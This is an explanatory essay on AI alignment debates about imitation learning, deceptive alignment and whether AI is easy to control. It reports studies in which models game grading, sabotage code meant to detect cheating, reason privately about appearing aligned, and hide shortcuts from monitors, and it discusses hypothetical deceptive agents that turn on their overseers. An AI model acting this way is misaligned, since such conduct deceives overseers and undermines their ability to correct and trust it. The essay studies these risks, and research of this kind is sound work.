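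In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and Hutter, Matthew Barnett objected that nobody has taken over the world because nobody could, so history isn't evidence of what people would do with that power. He agreed that imitation is probably safe, but only because it probably won't produce overwhelming power. Geoffrey Miller added that some people want humanity to die out, and that an AI might imitate them.

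Miller's point gives developers a reason to be careful about whom they copy. Barnett's point is harder to answer. The best available reply is that an accurate imitator also shares human limitations. Cohen and Hutter consider a model that is writing a story about a superintelligence. A human author could describe a takeover as a plot but couldn't supply a plan that would work in reality, so a faithful copy of the author couldn't either. This protection weakens as developers draw on abilities beyond the human level, which both janus and Yudkowsky think a predictor can have.

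*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) proves two things about an imitator that can ask a human for help, like the one Cohen and his co-authors proposed. Events that are unlikely under the human have a bounded probability under the imitator, and the imitator rapidly comes to ask for help less often. Ordinary language models don't learn this way, so the case for their safety rests on the simple argument and on Cohen and Hutter's replies to six objections. Most of these objections involve part of the network taking over the whole.

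#### A planner inside the imitator

Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that because people plan, a good imitator must be able to plan somewhere inside itself. Cohen and Hutter extend this point into the objection that the planning part will discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and will then control them.

They first reply that human planning is a bit lazy and far from optimal. A network needs to reproduce that kind of planning to predict people, and it is unclear why the network would need the kind that seizes every available resource.

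Their second reply is that a planner takes in a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. Suppose the network simulates someone who wants to manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account. The planner returns a series of keystrokes, which are stored in the computer's memory, but no email has been sent and no factory has started work. To act for itself, the planner would have to treat writing to that memory as its action and work out how this would affect the outside world, a calculation that simulating a person never requires.

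This reply is strong against the idea that an ability to plan brings a desire to act, and it fits janus's account, in which the detective's scheme belongs to the detective. But it assumes that the network plans only to simulate people, and a network might also plan how to use its own limited computation. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a planner would need to understand only the computation it manages, because its choices had never visibly affected anything else. The reply also offers little reassurance once developers connect the model to a real email account, because its keystrokes then take effect and safety depends on the model typing what a person would have typed.

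#### Deceptive alignment

In deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. The worry about imitation is that a network might contain an agent that knows it is in training, imitates humans faithfully so that training won't alter it, and acts on its own goal after release. No test of its imitation during training would reveal that goal.

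Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples involved reinforcement learning, although Hubinger holds that the argument applies to all machine learning. They also question the beliefs the agent would need, since it would have to believe that it is part of a computer on Earth and has a future beyond the next adjustment to the network. Training selects the agent only for helping with the current prediction, and it has never seen its choices affect the outside world. It would do equally well with a simpler set of beliefs, in which its actions matter only until the computation ends.

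This reply is weaker for language models than for imitators in general, because language models train on text that includes descriptions of how developers train and release them. Kulveit's loop adds examples of what earlier outputs did. Cohen and Hutter could answer that a network can know such facts without using them to choose actions, and that simulating a person doesn't require it to use them that way. But the facts would still be available to an agent.

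Their other reply seems better. Part of a deceptive network must work out what a human would do, or the imitation would fail. During training, the hidden agent only approves that part's answer every time. A component that always outputs "yes" would do as well, and the parameters that hold the agent's goals and schemes would be more useful for improving the predictions. Training should therefore gradually remove the agent. The agent can't prevent this by behaving well, because training still changes the network when the agent approves the answer, and the agent has no other safe choice that would let it influence those changes.

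Cohen and Hutter call this grounds for grave doubt rather than a knockdown argument, partly because it depends on the network's design. The agent and the imitating part might share parameters. Even then, they expect the agent to decay, just as a network that could identify both pictures and music would lose its ability to identify music if developers went on training it only on pictures. That assumes the agent's machinery doesn't improve the predictions. If the same planning ability both serves the agent and helps to predict people, training is much less likely to remove it. The argument also assumes that training continues to reward only imitation. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents trained to plan over the long term, which they consider a serious extinction risk.

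### Do assistants still act like characters?

Most people use language models that post-training has turned into assistants. If janus's picture still applies to these models, the assistant is one of many characters the network can produce, and further training might bring out another. Jan Betley and colleagues found evidence for this in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result researchers call emergent misalignment (recounted in Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

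Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with a control. They had GPT-4o write both secure and insecure answers to the original requests. Training on the insecure answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the secure ones did not, so the subject matter alone can't explain the effect.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report rates for a similar design in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They trained four openly available models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and trained control copies on good advice in the same field. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and another language model judged the answers. The models trained on harmful advice gave coherent, misaligned answers between 17 and 35 percent of the time. No control exceeded 0.42 percent, or one answer in 240.

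One explanation is that training on bad advice makes the network more likely to play a character who would give it, and that such a character also behaves badly elsewhere. Wang and colleagues looked for these characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into more interpretable parts. They found a "toxic persona" feature that responds most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters in human text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the altered models. Training on about 120 examples of secure code undid nearly all the measured misalignment, which is easier to explain if the earlier training had switched characters than if it had built a new set of goals.

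*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that training on insecure code may damage a model's ability to keep characters apart, in addition to changing which character it plays. When the researchers asked models to play a variety of people, the internal activity of a model trained on insecure code varied along fewer dimensions than that of the original model or a control trained on secure code.

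The link to human writing appears to be partly indirect. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found many stories of villains and domination. Training on lightly edited versions of such documents produced at most 4.6 percent misaligned answers, and in that case 32 percent of the answers were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents raised the rate to 10.4 percent, with much less incoherence. The researchers suggest that this training attaches a character the network had already learned to the role of assistant. They could not afford to test this directly by adding or removing the villain stories during pretraining.

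## Belrose and Pope's "AI is easy to control", its critics, and the effect of reward training

In their late 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope based their argument on the tools developers have for changing a network, rather than on what a text predictor is, as Janus had. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Pope had earlier won $50,000 in an essay contest for criticizing the idea that AI will suddenly grow more powerful and abandon human values, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

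### Two arguments in one essay

The essay compares training an AI with raising a child. Parents can offer role models, rewards and punishments, but they can't edit a child's brain, so their methods often misfire. Developers can read and change every weight, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes. Gradient descent changes them all at once:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss.

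For each weight, the gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient from the weights moves each one in the direction that lowers the loss. Belrose and Pope call this white-box optimization. They argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would dismantle the circuits behind the plan and reuse them to improve performance. Cohen and Hutter later made a similar argument about a deceptive agent inside an imitator.

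Steven Byrnes's critique, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), quotes further advantages from the essay. Developers control everything a model perceives, can repeat an experiment as often as they like, and can reset the model's memory after each one so that it can't adapt to being studied.

The essay's second argument, as quoted in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, is that a society's values can't be very complex, because almost everyone shares them and children learn them within a few years. Human text is full of these values, and language models can already judge the morality of complicated actions. Belrose and Pope therefore expect an AI to learn morality before it can overpower humanity, and then to want help staying moral. Each generation of controllable AIs could also help control the next.

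Only the argument about values relies on imitation. Developers use gradient descent for both reward training and imitation training, so the argument from access to the weights favors neither. In a comment on Byrnes's critique, Belrose denied that the case depends on future AI resembling a language model. She thought it would hold wherever developers use white-box optimization to align the system. That is plausible for the argument about weights. The argument about values also depends on the AI encountering human values early in training, and an agent that learned only from scores in simulated games might become very capable without encountering them.

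### Whether access to the weights gives control

*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a short reply to the essay, objects that having a network's weights is far from understanding what they do. It describes research on the inner workings of networks as slow and predicts that this research will show people how to build more capable systems before it shows them how to build safe ones. Pope responded that the essay's point had almost nothing to do with such research. He argued that white-box optimization controls a system better than rewards and punishments from outside, even if the person using it has no idea how the system works.

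Pope's response answers that objection, but much still depends on the choice of loss. *Some quick thoughts* describes an agent that wants something unrelated to human welfare and understands that it must score well in training to get it. Gradient descent would improve the agent's ability to score well without changing its goal. Belrose and Pope would answer that scheming wastes circuits that could do useful work. This seems reasonable for imitation, because a model rarely needs a secret plan of its own to predict what a person will write. It is less convincing for reward training on long tasks, where planning toward a distant goal can raise the score.

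*Quick takes* also accused the essay of confusing an AI that knows what people want with one that cares. Pope denied this too. He claimed that human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so an AI would come to act on them before it became dangerous. *Some quick thoughts* objected that gradient descent may later replace the network's early habits with a more general way of pursuing goals. This replacement could score well with many different goals, so it would not have to keep the old values.

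*Quick takes* uses one example to challenge the case for imitation itself. Suppose developers trained an AI on a huge record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts until it reasoned as he did. The AI might use his habits of thought to infer from its abilities, which no human has, that it isn't human, and then ask what it really wants. It could reason exactly like von Neumann and still reach conclusions he never would, because it had different motives. The example assumes that the AI has motives separate from those it imitates, which Cohen and Hutter doubt imitation training would produce.

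### When reward favors looking good

In a comment on Byrnes's critique, alignment researcher Sam Marks agreed with the optimists that developers have many advantages over parents, that evolution is often a misleading comparison, and that an AI should have little trouble imitating human value judgments. But he worried that reward training would still teach a model to deceive its evaluators. If evaluators give higher scores to work that merely looks good, training favors subtle errors they miss, however well the model has learned human values.

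Marks gave the example of a model that knows its overseers press a thumbs-up button when they are happy. Because the button press and the happiness always occur together in training, the model might come to value either one, and to a model that knows a lot about the world, the two are about equally simple. Developers could stop training before the model learns to trick anyone, but they would need evidence that its good behavior was already robust. Marks also warned that the problem could appear suddenly, because training can't reward a trick until the model is clever enough to carry it out.

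Pope's claim about the order of learning comes closest to a reply. A model that already cares about people when reward training begins might refuse to trick them. Whether it would keep refusing is partly an empirical question, and two later results from AI companies are relevant to it.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the test program exit early and report success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these cheats worked on them. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the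 work 12 percent of the time. About half of its answers to simple questions about its goals involved private reasoning about how to appear aligned. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when acting as an agent.

The researchers then told the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its other misaligned behavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. The reward and the amount of cheating were nearly the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the model interpreted the cheating. In human text, people who cheat against the rules often do other bad things, while people who exploit a loophole with permission usually don't. This fits the idea of a network selecting among characters, which research on emergent misalignment also supports.

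The experiment supports the optimists in one respect, since a line of text prevented most of the harm and worked because the model had learned from people. It also counts against them, because even though the developers had complete access to the weights, gradient descent strengthened the cheating that earned reward and produced sabotage as a side effect. The rates are weak evidence of how often released models behave this way, because the researchers had taught the model the cheats and picked tasks vulnerable to them.

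Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that, in a different training run, developers who meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The white-box optimization worked as specified, but it made the model harder to monitor. Marks had worried about this gap between what evaluators can see and what they want.

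Google does not deliberately penalize written reasoning, and it gave the accident as an example of why. Belrose and Pope could fairly cite this as a case of developers noticing a bad method and avoiding it. Google also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although it occasionally tried to game its grading during training.

### Whether each generation can control the next

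Belrose and Pope extended their argument to superhuman AI by proposing that each controllable generation would help control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on Byrnes's critique, agreed that this works if each generation can ensure that its successor is aligned in a fairly strong sense. But developers might achieve something weaker, safeguards that keep the next generation from causing a catastrophe while people use it to speed up their work.

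He offered a counterexample in which every AI smarter than humans is deceptively aligned. These AIs cooperate while people can check their work, then turn on them once the tasks become extremely hard to oversee. Each earlier generation would have looked controllable, so people could not have predicted the failure from its record. Christiano's iterated amplification has the same weakness.

Greenblatt was moderately optimistic about using roughly human-level systems, which he thought could greatly speed up safety research. But he put the risk of catastrophe from such systems at about 15 percent on the default path, partly because companies would run enormous numbers of them at high speed. He thought a total risk estimate below 1 percent was too low without a fuller account of how people would handle superhuman models. Marks agreed and asked Belrose and Pope for a stronger argument than the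 expectation that repeated improvement would work. "AI is easy to control" replies that an AI that had learned morality first would want its successors to be moral too. That would help only if the first AI had those values and could tell whether its successor shared them.

### Agents that keep learning

Byrnes found many of the optimists' claims plausible for systems trained like current language models, but he thought the essay didn't apply to the kind of AI whose safety he studies. This possible "brain-like" AI would learn a model of the world, use reward to estimate how promising each situation is, and choose its actions accordingly. It would also keep changing its weights while it worked.

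His first reason was that controlling what an agent perceives may give little control over what it thinks, since a person lying in bed can have a new idea about string theory. Second, a person can keep a secret desire for years without their brain erasing it, which suggests that ongoing learning doesn't always remove hidden goals. Third, if an agent learns from everything it does, the results of experiments run on it yesterday may no longer hold after it reads this morning's newspaper.

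Belrose replied that developers can test this continuing learning by letting the agent learn in different environments and watching what happens. They can also interrupt its reasoning, restore an earlier version, or make it explain itself in ordinary language. She didn't see why anyone should expect the human reward system to erase every secret desire, or how Byrnes knew that it wasn't doing so. Her points about testing and restoring are good and apply to almost any AI that runs as software. But developers will restore an earlier version only if they notice a problem, and the accident Google reported shows that a model's explanations can become less informative under training.

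### Byrnes's argument that learning dilutes imitation

Byrnes developed the objection further in February 2026, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He argues that only two methods have let AI systems do impressive things across many domains. One is imitation, which he thinks accounts for nearly all the abilities of current language models and for their lack of ruthlessness, since most of the people they imitate aren't ruthless. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which a system searches for whatever actions bring about the outcomes it is set to pursue. This search tends to distort harmless-sounding goals, so that "it's bad to lie", for example, becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

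Byrnes expects superintelligence to need the second method, and he explains why with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box with a virtual world. Humans in a similar position invented writing, science and industry without any outside source of training data. To do the same, the models would have to develop new fields and then build further fields on those. Byrnes argues that they couldn't keep all this in their context windows, the text a model can take into account at one time, so they would have to keep updating their weights.

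Something must then decide which new ideas enter the weights. Byrnes thinks that if the models kept whatever seemed right to them, their errors would compound until the process failed. The selection therefore needs an objective that measures whether ideas work. Over the centuries, a growing share of what the models have learned comes from that selection rather than from people. If each century added as much training material as the original human text, human text would make up 1 percent of the total after 99 centuries. Byrnes concludes that the niceness the models got from pretraining would be diluted and replaced by ruthless pursuit of the objective.

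Byrnes believes that language models can't do this sort of open-ended work at all, and that superintelligence will probably come from another kind of AI. His earlier essay *Foom & Doom 2* argues at greater length that future AI will get its competence from reinforcement learning. His doubts about language models look weaker after the events of 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed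 open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026).

These results make it hard to argue that language models can go only a small step beyond what people have written. They don't show what would happen in the sealed box. People had posed the problems, and by Alpöge's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Claude pulled ahead of its human guide only near the end. Lean's checker also provides the kind of objective test that Byrnes says long-running discovery needs, and most fields have no equivalent. The checker's objective is also narrow. It rewards only valid proofs, not money or influence, so a model may be able to make a lot of progress in mathematics without the ruthlessness Byrnes fears.

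#### Whether a trained character would last

A commenter on Byrnes's post accepted that models would need to update their weights but doubted that this would erase their character. Developers could continue character training, which teaches a model to behave like a particular kind of person, throughout the later learning. People interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens them. They also choose many of their own subgoals and tend to notice when success at one conflicts with what they care about. The commenter thought these influences would more likely than not keep human-level AIs decent, but was somewhat less sure about superintelligence.

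The reply exposes a gap in the dilution argument, since human text could shrink to 1 percent of the training material and still shape how the model responds to the other 99 percent. Byrnes answered that character training depends on human text. A model trained to write "I will be honest" becomes more honest because, in human writing, honest behavior usually follows such statements. If every book showed people lying right after promising honesty, the same training would make the model dishonest. He argued that the further the weights drift from pretraining, the less reason there is to expect character training to work.

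This dependence on ordinary meanings also seems to explain why Anthropic's change of instructions worked. The model had to connect permission to cheat with the harmless kinds of rule-bending that people write about. If Byrnes is right, such methods will weaken as learning continues, though developers could slow the drift by mixing human text into the later training.

Developers could also use a separate AI with fixed weights to judge the model's conduct. Byrnes thought that strong training against a fixed judge would teach the model to fool it, while weak training would eventually fail to correct the model. Another commenter suggested that pretending to be good may be harder than being good, especially when overseers can inspect an AI's workings and test it under many conditions. The commenter added that people who try to exploit their friends tend to end up with fewer friends. Byrnes replied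 that keeping two stories straight is easy, since people can discuss a television show's plot and then its actors without confusing the two. He thought most people find lying tiring because they aren't sociopaths.

That commenter also asked Byrnes whether he would change his mind if models remained benign once reinforcement learning dominated their training. Byrnes said that reward would have to matter so much that pretraining no longer had any real influence, and that spending more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pretraining wouldn't be enough. By that standard, neither Anthropic's experiment nor Google's accident tests his prediction, because both involved language models that were still strongly influenced by human text.
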